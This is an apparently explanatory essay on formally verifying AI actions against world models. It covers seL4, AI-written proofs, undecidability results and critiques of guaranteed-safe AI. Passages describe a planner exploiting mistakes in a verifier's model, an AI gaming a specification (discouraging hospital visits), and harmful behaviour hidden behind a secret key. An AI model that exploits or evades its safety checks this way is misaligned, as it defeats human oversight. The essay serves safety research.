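| Interrupts and a new way to organize memory | 12% of the prototype's code changed, 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
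| Single-use permission to reply to a message | less than 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

The last change was small, but verifying it took 17 per cent of the original proof effort. The kernel had created and deleted permissions only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants relied on that. The new feature created and deleted them all the time. The effort needed to verify a change therefore depends more on how many invariants it breaks than on how much code it touches.

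### Proofs written by AI

A proof for one small kernel took twenty person-years, which made such proofs impractical for most software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem that took a few weeks.

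The proofs started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 such tests, the proofs establish that the compiled program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that the programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

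The guarantee holds in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, for a program that does one thing at a time, has all its code in a single file and uses a fixed amount of memory. It doesn't cover parts of a library that the test never reaches, or wrong answers that no assertion checks for. Claude also fixed bugs, so some of the proofs are about repaired code. It found no proof for some targets.

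The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The seL4 proof has 200,000 lines, or about 27 per line of C covered. The comparison is rough, because a line of C does more than a single instruction does and seL4's proof establishes much more than the absence of crashes. But in both cases the proof is tens of times as long as the program, whereas a list of joint states would have been too long to store.

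*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google, describes AI-written proofs about the encryption code of the messaging service Signal. The proofs have about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for the processor. A small program checks the proofs so that nobody has to read them, but people still have to read the specification and the model of the machine. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), by two employees of a verification company, argues that the bottleneck has moved from finding proofs to writing specifications and choosing the right model.

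A more realistic model of the machine makes the proofs longer. Most people run these libraries on processors other than RISC-V and with glibc, the usual standard library on Linux. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for a program on the more common x86 processor with glibc. Before starting its own work, such a program typically runs about ten times as many different instructions as it would in the simpler setting. One routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions instead of 14. The proof assumes one specific processor and no interference from outside the program.

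### Where the rules are written down

The proofs for seL4 and the 123 libraries are examples of global modelling, because they don't cover only the relevant parts of a program. Anthropic's proofs cover whole test programs, and seL4's covers all of the kernel's C code except the part that starts the machine. Needing to model every part doesn't always rule out a safety check. It may only mean that the check takes a lot of resources, and that amount can fall quickly, as it did between 2009 and 2026.

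Software has two properties that reduce the work of verifying it. Its rules are already written down, since the code determines what the program does and the processor's manual defines each instruction. Its parts also tend to affect one another through narrow interfaces, such as a fixed set of requests, so the guarantees between them stay short. seL4's designers gave up some features to get the second property.

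At the waterworks, an AI could probably prove a good deal about the programs that control the 20 parts. It would have more trouble with the pumps, which wear out in ways that no manual fully describes, and writing proofs faster doesn't reveal how worn they are. The lock-keeper downstream has no written rules. The verifier can allow for any behaviour by the lock-keeper, as seL4's proof does for user programs. But the hardware keeps user programs out of the kernel's memory, and nothing stops the lock-keeper from shutting the gates during a release. That possibility raised the risk of a flood from 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. A mechanical catch that holds the gates open whenever the sluice is open would bring the risk back to 0.2 per cent, and the verifier would need to model the catch instead of the lock-keeper.

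## What hardness and undecidability results show

Several recent papers argue that no verifier could check a highly capable AI, however well engineers arranged its surroundings. They rely on theorems about problems that computers can't solve, or can solve only slowly. It's easy to run three different claims together here:

- No algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Such a problem is undecidable.
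- Every algorithm is slow in some cases. Such a problem is hard.
- This particular case needs information from nearly every part of the model, so its uncertainty is spread.

The first two claims are about infinite families of cases. A single yes-or-no question is never undecidable, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. The third claim is about a single case, and targeted refinement fails because of it.

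A problem can be hard even when its uncertainty is concentrated in one place. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A controller keeps a sluice shut for as many days as the last digit of the smaller prime, and the dam overflows if the sluice is still shut on the eighth day. All the uncertainty is in that one digit, and anyone who learned the prime could confirm it with a single division, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the prime in a reasonable time. The lamp with 100 switches is the reverse case, because a child can work out whether it is lit by counting, but has to look at every switch.

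Showing that uncertainty is spread out requires a count of the facts that a verdict needs, which certificate complexity provides. A theorem about running time doesn't provide that count, and neither does the result that checking systems of many synchronized parts is very probably slow.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice proved the most general theorem about undecidable software in 1953. It applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as "always returns a release below 50 cubic metres a second". No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof, which starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing had shown in 1936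 that this problem is undecidable.

1. Take any program and input, and call the program M.
2. Write a second program that first runs M on that input, ignores the result, and then behaves like some program that has the property.
3. If M stops, the second program has the property. If M never stops, the second program never returns anything, so it lacks the property.
4. An algorithm that could always decide the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

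(If a program that never returns anything has the property, the same argument works with the roles exchanged.)

The theorem assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. It covers only properties of a program's behaviour, and many properties of its text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, are easy to decide. It also rules out only a checker that answers yes or no correctly for every program, whereas a gatekeeper may refuse any program it can't prove safe. A sound gatekeeper must therefore refuse some safe programs or never finish checking them. The effect could be serious or trivial. The seL4 kernel has a proof of correctness even though the theorem covers its programming language.

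Rice's theorem means that no method of choosing new facts can make the refinement loop end on every program. This doesn't mean that the uncertainty spreads. The loop could run forever on the short program with *x* and *y*, even though the single fact *x* = *y* settled the verdict.

### Exact answers and small tolerances

In a hybrid system, some quantities change continuously while others jump. A dam with a sluice is an example, since the water level rises and falls while the sluice switches between open and shut. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved in 1995 that no algorithm can decide, for every hybrid system, whether it can reach a given state. This holds even if every quantity changes at a constant rate between jumps. The problem becomes decidable if each quantity must also restart from a value in a fixed range whenever its rate changes.

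The proof stores whole numbers in a physical quantity, such as the level in a tank. A level of 1/2 metre stands for 1, a level of 1/4 metre for 2, and so on, so halving the level adds 1 and doubling it subtracts 1. A few such levels are enough to imitate any computer, so predicting the system would solve the halting problem. But no real tank could store the number 40, because it needs a level of less than a trillionth of a metre, far smaller than an atom.

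Eugene Asarin and Ahmed Bouajjani showed in 2001 how much undecidability depends on this unrealistic precision. For many kinds of hybrid system in a bounded region, if the system would stay out of harmful states even under some small constant disturbance, a procedure can always confirm this. Otherwise the procedure may run forever. A gatekeeper can still use the procedure, because it can stop waiting and refuse approval.

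Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, get an answer in every case by allowing a numerical tolerance δ. Suppose the question is whether the water stays below 50 metres all week, and δ is 1 centimetre. Their algorithm returns one of two answers:

- The water stays below 50 metres.
- The water does not stay below 49.99 metres.

If the peak lies between the two levels, both answers are true and the algorithm may return either. Numerical methods can fail to answer an exact question when the peak is exactly 50 metres, because every calculation leaves some error. With the tolerance, the algorithm can calculate the level to within a few millimetres and stop. The first answer is a full proof of safety, so the tolerance never causes the check to approve a dangerous action.

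The theorem requires every quantity to stay within known bounds. It allows any function that a computer can calculate to any desired accuracy, including sines, exponentials and the solutions of well-behaved differential equations. If either the bounds or the tolerance is removed, the general problem is undecidable. *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) argues that little is lost by allowing the tolerance, because a system that a tiny disturbance could make unsafe is hardly safe in practice. *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) applies the method to hybrid systems.

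The tolerance makes the problem decidable, but it can still be hard to solve. Gao and colleagues show that it is NP-complete for simple questions with sines and exponentials, and PSPACE-complete for some questions with differential equations. The tolerance also helps less in a chaotic system, where a tiny disturbance may soon grow large enough to cause harm, and the check may correctly report this possibility.

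### Plans made without seeing the whole state

Adding a tolerance doesn't make every undecidable problem decidable. In planning under partial observation, the planner knows the rules and the probabilities but can't see the full state. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such problem, whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability. The problem stays undecidable even if it is guaranteed that either some plan almost always succeeds or every plan almost always fails.

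The theorem depends on an unlimited planning horizon. With a fixed horizon and finitely many actions, there are finitely many plans, so a computer could in principle try them all. If later rewards count for less, a computer can ignore the distant future and still approximate the true value to any desired accuracy.

A gatekeeper usually has an easier task than a planner, because it checks a policy rather than finding one. If the policy uses a limited amount of memory and the world model has finitely many states, the gatekeeper can compute the chance of harm by solving a set of linear equations. The problem becomes hard again if the model contains another party whose behaviour is unknown and who can't see everything.

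Suppose a lock-keeper will shut the gates on one of the next ten days. Each day, the river independently has a 10 per cent chance of being high, and shutting the gates on a high day floods the town. A lock-keeper who can't see the river has a 10 per cent chance of causing a flood, whichever day they choose. The verifier can calculate this in such a small case. If the time is unlimited and the rules are more complicated, it may have to simplify, for example by assuming that the lock-keeper can see the river. The worst lock-keeper then waits for a high day, and the upper bound on the probability of a flood rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

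This is a sound over-approximation, and finding the worst behaviour in it is a standard calculation. So the verifier can avoid an undecidable problem, though the resulting bound may be vacuous.

### How far neural network verifiers reach

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given ranges makes such a network produce an output that breaks a given rule.

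It is easy to see where the hardness comes from. If *x*, *y* and *z* are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y* − *z*)

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Units like this can evaluate logical formulas, and finding values that make a formula true is the classic NP-complete problem.

A network is easy to check if every unit stays on one side of zero for all permitted inputs, because the network is then a linear function. Fifty units that could be on either side allow up to 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15. The best verifiers use targeted refinement to avoid listing them all. They calculate rough bounds for the whole network, then split cases only where the bounds are too loose.

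*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes what neural network verification tools now attempt. The competition set 3,618 problems about 553 networks. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but only 18 of the problems concern it, and some of those change a single pixel. The vision transformers, the competition's closest relatives of language models, have at most 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, whereas large language models have many billions of parameters. The vision transformers classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

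The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty. One set of image generators has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so there is far less to search than with a small picture, which has 3,072 colour values. Progress may also speed up. Over two months, researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude write the tool that came second.

Competitions before 2026 accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as right. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the conditions exactly, but the output could miss by up to 0.0001. A tool still got points for such a counterexample but couldn't use it to overturn another tool's proof. Many of the proofs are about networks that calculate with exact numbers, but real computers round.

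Most of the problems test whether a small change to an input can change a label or move a number out of range. A few include a simple model of something the network controls, such as a small drone. None requires a model of what people do with the network's output. A verifier could therefore solve all 3,618 without being able to check whether a piece of advice is safe to follow.

### Finding a proof and checking one

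Hardness theorems mostly concern the search for an answer, and a gatekeeper can leave the search to the AI that proposes the action and check only the finished proof. This works only if a proof of manageable length exists. One bad input is a short proof that a neural network is unsafe. Nobody knows a kind of proof that is short for every safe network, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent formal system that can express enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, leaves some true statements without a proof of any length.

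Gumbau Mezquita accepts that checking stays fast when the AI has to supply the proof, but objects that the AI must then give up safe actions whose proofs are too long. This is a real drawback, but any sound check already refuses some safe actions. The size of the drawback depends on which actions people want from the AI, and a theorem about all possible programs can't measure that.

### From hard formulas to AI policies

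Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying the safety of a highly expressive AI is intractable. The proof takes a logical formula with *m* yes-or-no variables and constructs a policy that acts safely on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. The policy is therefore perfectly safe only if every input makes the formula true. Checking this is coNP-complete, or about as hard as proving that an instance of an NP-complete problem has no solution. The argument is correct for any permitted error rate below 2^−*m*, which is less than one of the 2^*m* possible inputs.

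Yao then applies the result to an error rate of one in a billion, which society might demand of powerful systems. But the proof covers only error rates below 2^−*m*, so it applies to one in a billion only if *m* is at most 29. A computer that checks a million inputs a second can go through all 2^29 inputs in nine minutes. With 100 variables, the proof applies only to error rates below about 10^−30. If the inputs come at random from a known distribution, three billion tests without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, whatever the value of *m*.

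Yao answers the objection that worst cases may be rare by arguing that a powerful AI will search for the inputs on which safety fails. This is a good reason to demand a proof that covers every input. However, coNP-completeness is about the worst policy for a verifier to check, not the worst input to a given policy. An AI could deliberately write policies that are hard to check, but a sound gatekeeper would refuse them.

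Another of Yao's constructions hides harmful behaviour behind a secret cryptographic key, so verifying the policy is as hard as breaking the cipher. Here too, the problem is hard even though all the uncertainty is concentrated in the key.

Yao also claims that the safe settings of a ReLU network's parameters have zero volume, so that training would almost certainly miss them. The proof fails because it uses a safety margin that changes continuously with the parameters. If a network has more margin than it needs, every sufficiently small change to its parameters leaves it safe, so the safe settings around it fill a region with positive volume. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (about 0.4 per cent) met a limit of 1 per cent on the probability of a hazard.

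A short research summary by Young (2025), *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports a similar result about an AI's understanding of its instructions. Each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and the task is to find a combination of meanings that satisfies a list of constraints. Young shows that this task is NP-complete by translating logical formulas into such lists. Young infers that any practical system that makes such judgments quickly must use heuristics and leave some cases unchecked. But the task may be easy for a particular set of instructions. For example, twenty ambiguous terms have about a million combinations, and a computer can try them all.

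In his second argument, Young treats harm and the specification as random variables and concludes that the specification always contains less information about harm than a complete account would. This is true if the specification doesn't fully determine what is harmful, which seems a fair assumption. But a cautious specification can be incomplete and still safe. Suppose 50 of 100 equally likely actions are harmful, and the specification permits only 20, all of them harmless. It contains about 0.24 of the 1 bit needed to sort every action correctly, yet it permits no harm. Someone still has to know that those 20 actions are harmless, and the role of a world model is to help establish that.

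### A program that consults its own judge

Panigrahy and Sharan show in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. An accurate and trusted system must therefore fail to solve some problem that a person can provably solve.

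Call the system A, and let its task be to judge whether programs always stop. The proof uses a program that works like this:

1. It receives some program P, together with a record of A's work on P.
2. It checks that the record is genuine and ends with the conclusion that P always stops. If not, it stops at once.
3. Otherwise, it runs P on the same program and record, and returns something different from P's result.

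If A is accurate, this program always stops, because it runs P only after A has correctly shown that P stops. But A can never show that the program itself stops. If it could, someone could give the program a copy of itself and the record of A's work, and the program would have to return something different from its own result, which is impossible. So A has to return "don't know", even though anyone who assumes A is accurate can prove that the program stops.

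The same holds when the task is to judge whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that A always stops and never enters one. But when a gatekeeper answers "don't know", it refuses the program, so no harm gets through. The theorem provides one program that each system cannot judge, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also suggest, more speculatively, that programs that call a general-purpose AI may not be far-fetched. To create the paradox, though, a program must both call the gatekeeper and enter a harmful state if the gatekeeper approves it.

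Their theorem about graph reachability is an example of hardness without spread. For any size *T*, they construct a graph in which one point can't be reached from another. Anyone who assumes that the algorithm A is accurate can prove this in a few lines, whatever the size, but A itself must either run for almost *T* steps or answer "don't know".

### An AI that rewrites itself

An AI that changes its own code might invalidate an earlier safety proof. Gumbau Mezquita considers a fixed rule that turns every program into its next version, where the next version's behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour. Suppose the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never returns anything is unsafe and stays unsafe. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next change will preserve its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the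 property of keeping the same safety status.

The theorem is right, but Gumbau Mezquita concludes from it that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only if a system's behaviour eventually stops changing. A small counterexample refutes this. Suppose that version *t* of a controller always releases

50 × *t* / (*t* + 1)

cubic metres a second, and that releases below 50 are safe. The first version releases 25, the second about 33 and the third 37.5. The controller never stops changing, and one line of algebra proves that every version is safe. The update rule can still turn a release of 10 into a release of 100, so it meets the theorem's conditions. Nobody can predict its effect on every program, but its effect on this controller is obvious.

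A self-modifying AI could use the same idea on a larger scale by adopting a new version only if a fixed checker accepts a proof that the version is safe and keeps the checker in place. This might slow the AI's progress a great deal, but it would not rule out all progress.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using another AI as a supervisor leads to an endless regress, because an adequate supervisor must be as general as the AI it supervises and so needs a supervisor too. A small, fixed proof checker stops the regress because it doesn't have to predict everything the AI might do.

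Gumbau Mezquita also relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which rules out an algorithm that recognizes exactly those statements of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this blocks any attempt to certify an AI for all finite hardware and surroundings at once, but accepts that exhaustive search can decide the question for one fixed finite system, although the search may take far too long. A gatekeeper checks an action against one world model at a time, and can refuse the action if the search takes too long.

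The paper's most practical theorem covers verifiers that check only a program's outputs on a finite list of inputs. If such a verifier accepts every program that passes, someone can write a program that behaves well on the list and badly elsewhere. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the code, because a proof from the code can cover infinitely many inputs.

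### Systems that engineers design for verification

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates provably safe AI, argues against people who cite the halting problem that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their systems to be verifiable. His favourite comparison is with bridges. Engineers build them according to rules about structures and materials, and know under what conditions the rules hold. An AI that designs a bridge could supply a proof that it has followed these rules. Omohundro wants infrastructure to refuse any AI request that lacks such a proof.

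Engineers can avoid most of the impossibility arguments by designing systems to be easy to verify. Rice's theorem is about all possible programs, but seL4's designers had to verify only one, which they had simplified for that purpose. Some useful designs are hard to verify, however, and engineers who insist on a proof have to do without them.

The reply works outside the system only as far as engineers can rebuild the surroundings or put a barrier around them. The mechanical catch on the lock gates is one such change, and Young proposes physical limits on a robot's speed, force and reach. These limits hold whatever the software does.

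Suppose an AI writes a program that sends ordinary requests to other people's servers. One server runs an old database with a bug that nobody has found, and a harmless-looking series of requests would crash it. Even if the AI has a correct proof of what the program sends, the verifier would also need a model of every server the program might contact to prove that it does no damage. The operators could let the program contact only servers with verified software, but today that would exclude most of the internet.

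Missing knowledge is usually the obstacle to proofs about systems that nobody designed for verification, such as rivers, immune systems and housing markets. Neither a faster algorithm nor a better proof checker can supply that knowledge. For example, whether a new drug harms a particular patient is a single yes-or-no question, so it can't be undecidable, but researchers may not know enough about that patient's cells to answer it.

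## The argument that open-ended AI actions defeat local refinement

An action is open-ended if its consequences depend on how people, institutions, software and nature respond to it, and no barrier limits how far they spread. Publishing a flood forecast for every house in a valley is open-ended in this sense. Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that a model-based check can't handle such actions, because it would need knowledge that nobody has. Different critics make different parts of the argument, which fit together like this:

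1. Whether an open-ended action does harm depends on its effects through people, institutions, software and nature.
2. The uncertainty that could change the verdict is spread over all of these.
3. Refining a few parts of the world model therefore leaves the safety bound vacuous.
4. No narrower version of the action avoids the problem and is still useful.

It follows that the check must either refuse nearly every open-ended action or use a model of nearly everything.

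Andrew Dickson comes closest to making the whole argument in his 2024 critique of the approach. He argues that a chatbot's answer may end up on social media, in a political speech or in an email to a stranger, so the people who build the world model can't tell in advance whose minds it has to cover. He also thinks that a guarantee with 50 per cent confidence would need a model almost as detailed as one with nearly 100 per cent, which would mean that the early refinements achieve very little.

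Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that developers who use a world model still have to show that it matches a partly unknown reality. He would rather they spent that time working out what could go wrong. He has also ridiculed the idea of building sound over-approximations with non-vacuous bounds, but he likes formal verification as one method among several.

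In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, another critic argued that predicting the quantities that matter for safety is as hard as predicting the whole world, since those quantities may depend on anything else. The critic compared this to predicting the next word in scientific papers, but only in lower case, which sounds like a narrower task but is just as hard.

### Many causes, but how many matter?

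Few people dispute that open-ended actions work through many channels, but the uncertainty about the verdict need not be spread over all of them. Some channels may matter as little as where each raindrop lands in the reservoir.

A defender of the paper argued in the same discussion that proving an AI safe may not require a detailed model of the world. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure, under certain assumptions, without predicting what its users will do. Someone can be almost sure that a randomly chosen building has a door without being able to guess its floor plan. Similarly, a verifier might need only a modest model to prove that an AI never copies itself to an outside computer. The defender accepted that more ambitious specifications would need more detail.

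In these examples, the specification names a narrow kind of harm. In a similar example from Dalrymple, someone who knows nothing about music can still protect an audience's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. That rule needs no model of the song, but it would not prevent a song from starting a riot. How far the uncertainty spreads therefore depends on the specification as well as the action. For broad specifications such as "no harm to anyone", neither side has counted how many parts of a model would need refining, so the claim that nearly all of them would is still a conjecture.

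### Uncertain models and untested assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues expected the objection that the world is too complex to model, and they give three replies. The first is to build uncertainty into the model, which keeps the bound true but doesn't make it low enough to be useful. As the critic in the online discussion asked, "If we're conservative over a million models, how will we ever do anything?"

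They also reply that every method for making AI safe assumes something about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. If nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a specification holds, then presumably nobody can ensure it any other way.

This is a fair point about guarantees, but people can often put an upper limit on a risk without understanding its causes. Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug and none of them has a severe reaction. Researchers can then be 95 per cent confident that the risk for similar people is below 0.1 per cent, even if nobody knows what the drug does inside a cell, because the trial observes the outcome directly instead of checking each possible cause.

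The trial does assume that future patients will resemble its participants. A world model could also include the trial's result as a single number instead of a detailed account of the body. So uncertainty that is spread over the causes of harm may be easy to resolve by observing the outcome. But someone must first try the action many times, and many open-ended actions happen only once or change the people who would take part in the next trial.

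### What a dangerous AI has to know

The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably. In their remaining reply, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can do this, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models.

A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, gives this some support. They consider an agent that can achieve many different goals, each a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They show how to work out the probabilities of events in the agent's world just from its choices. The method repeatedly offers the agent two incompatible goals, and the choice indicates which one is more likely to succeed. If the true probability that an action leads from one state to another is *p*, the error in the estimate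 is at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

An agent that is good at long tasks must therefore have learned an accurate world model, even if its designers didn't build one in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their world.

But the model may be poor at predicting rare events, which matter most for safety. For an agent with a δ of 0.1 that can handle about 220 sub-goals in a row, the formula guarantees an estimate within 10% of the true value when an event's probability is one half. When the probability is 1 in 1,000, the same guarantee requires about 220,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent may never need to learn some of the unlikely transitions. Their theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any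 state of the world to any other, so it doesn't cover permanent harm.

A planner also has an easier task than a verifier, because it needs only one path that works and can correct itself along the way. Suppose an AI tries to break into computers, and each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of success. After 44 attempts, it has a 99 per cent chance of having got into at least one. A verifier that was wrong nine times out of ten would be useless, because it has to rule out every path to harm before the first attempt.

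The reply is more convincing for plans that allow no second attempt. An AI that could carry out such plans reliably would need an accurate model of whatever they depend on, and the AI might help people build a similar model for the verifier. But a plan may damage things it doesn't depend on. For example, an AI that diverts a river to cool a data centre needs to know how much water the river carries, but it doesn't need to know who drinks from the wells downstream.

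### Searching for the model's mistakes

A planner that searches for approved actions tends to find the places where the model is wrong. Suppose an AI considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 would do serious harm, and the check catches 99 of those. If the AI picked one of the approved plans at random, the chance of serious harm would be about 1 in 10,000. But the one harmful plan that got through may have the best predicted result, because it takes a shortcut that the model should have ruled out. An AI that picks plans by their predicted results will then choose it every time, even if it has no wish to do harm.

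When people discover the mistake, they can correct that part of the model. The AI then searches again and chooses another plan that passes the check only because the model is wrong. If the model has 50 such mistakes in different places, each local repair leaves the others for the AI to exploit. The defender in the online discussion acknowledged that a chess program checked against a slightly wrong model of the rules "might be targeting these errors".

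A sound model prevents this because it contains no such mistakes for the AI to find, however long the AI searches. The search may even help, because an AI that gains nothing from refused plans has a reason to look for plans that are easy to verify.

Nobody can prove that a model of the outside world is sound, and every refinement could make it unsound. Chip designers can test each path to harm against the complete design, so they remove only the paths that aren't real. A town or an immune system has no complete design to test against, so experts have to judge whether a path is real. A model that allows anything to happen is certainly sound, but refining it means ruling some things out, and one of them may be possible.

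Suppose each refinement independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruling out a real path to harm. The chance that the model contains at least one such mistake is about 1 per cent after ten refinements and about 63 per cent after a thousand. When uncertainty is spread out, resolving it takes more refinements, which makes the finished model more likely to have a gap that the planner can find.

Even a sound model leaves the AI some room to do harm. If risky plans bring better results, the AI may regularly choose plans whose risk is just below the ceiling. It may also exploit the difference between what the specification forbids and what people meant it to forbid. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. For example, if a specification uses hospital admissions to measure harm, an AI could satisfy it by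 discouraging sick people from going to hospital.

One remedy is to give the AI less choice. Ammann suggests asking it to prove both that its solution is correct and that no other solution is. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer. A weaker version limits the number of options. Suppose one in a million approved plans is harmful because of mistakes in the model, and the AI has to choose from 1,000 approved plans drawn at random. The chance that it chooses a harmful plan is at most 1 in 1,000, however cleverly it chooses. But a smaller set of options is also less likely to include a very good plan.

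### Where the check would refuse

Ammann largely accepts that such guarantees can't cover some actions. She thinks the guarantees suit domains that scientists understand well and that chaos doesn't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains. She excludes chatbots, because language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She also thinks the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their differences average out. For example, a power grid operator can predict the evening demand of a million households without knowing when any particular family will cook. Ammann expects that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of problems.

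Dalrymple adds that this kind of failure is safe. If the verifier can't prove a low enough bound, the AI's plan never leaves containment, so the project may be disappointing but it doesn't cause a disaster.

That is true of the action itself, but refusing to act can also be dangerous, as with the storm at the reservoir. If an AI with a gatekeeper refuses most requests, people may also turn to one without. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks it would be hard to keep AI systems as mere tools, because anyone can ask a tool what to do next, carry out the answer and repeat.

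How much this matters depends on how much useful work the check would approve. One critic asked for an estimate of what share of all economically valuable work that would be. Another thought that running a robot factory was about the least an AI should be able to do, and found it implausible that anyone could prove such a factory safe. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that checking will take less work over time, since developers can reuse specifications and verification methods for each new AI system. Reuse would make it easier to approve actions that developers already know enough to check, but it wouldn't supply the knowledge needed to check the others.

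### Running an unfamiliar program

The critics' main example involves a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. Suppose an AI asks to run a program it has written, and the only safety requirement is that a screen always correctly shows which programs are running on the computer. A zero-day somewhere in the operating system might let the program falsify the display.

The critic in the discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues says people would "never be able to run any code" if the world model couldn't distinguish programs that exploit such flaws from harmless ones. The critic thinks a world model that could distinguish them must be nearly as intelligent as the AI it is checking.

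A middle option is for the verifier to show that the program can't exploit any flaw in the computer, without showing that the computer has none. If the program only adds up a column of numbers and prints the total, the verifier may be able to prove that it makes no requests to the operating system except to print. Most of the uncertainty is then about the printing routine. The check would reject programs that make less predictable requests, including many harmless programs.

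The operators could also replace the operating system's kernel with a verified one, such as seL4, whose proof holds no matter what the programs running on it do. Ammann reports that verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers in an American military research programme, even on a crewed helicopter. One critic asked whether verified computers would cost about the same as ordinary ones. AI-written proofs have since made this more plausible for software.

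Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. For example, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change the data in neighbouring rows, and a proof about the code alone doesn't rule this out.

For a program that runs in isolation, then, the uncertainty need not cover the whole world. Such programs can be very useful, for instance for designing a bridge or planning a timetable. But a program that has to contact other people's computers again faces the problem of the old database with an unknown bug, and cutting it off from those computers would defeat its purpose.

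### Synthesizing a DNA sequence

DNA synthesis machines make DNA to order, and someone could use one to make a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI that would verify, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a cautious limit. Its world model would describe how the structure of molecules relates to disease.

Dickson thinks this is far out of reach. He argues that scientists would have to simulate a new virus and the whole body for years to predict exactly how the virus would affect someone. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says such a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", partly because biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the body does.

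Ammann replies that the verifier doesn't need to predict the illness. A virus has to get into a cell to infect anyone, so the verifier could compare every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, it would model a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius and check whether the viral protein could help the virus get in. If no viral protein could, the virus would be harmless to people.

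As an invented example, 10 viral proteins and 3,000 human proteins would make 30,000 pairs. The verifier would have to clear every pair, so the uncertainty is spread over the pairs. But building 30,000 similar models of tiny patches takes far less work than modelling one body. Ammann accepts that the check would also refuse some useful gene therapies.

The verifier would be sound only for the kind of harm it covers. A crop disease would pass, and a virus that can't infect people now but could evolve to do so might pass too. Some viruses need several proteins working together to enter a cell, so the verifier would also have to consider combinations. Dickson notes that a DNA sequence can do harm in ways other than as a virus.

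Omohundro would avoid most of the biology by letting the machine make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The choice of rule makes a great difference to what the verifier has to model:

| Rule for the machine | What the verifier has to model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Make nothing on a list of known pathogens | the machine | new pathogens pass |
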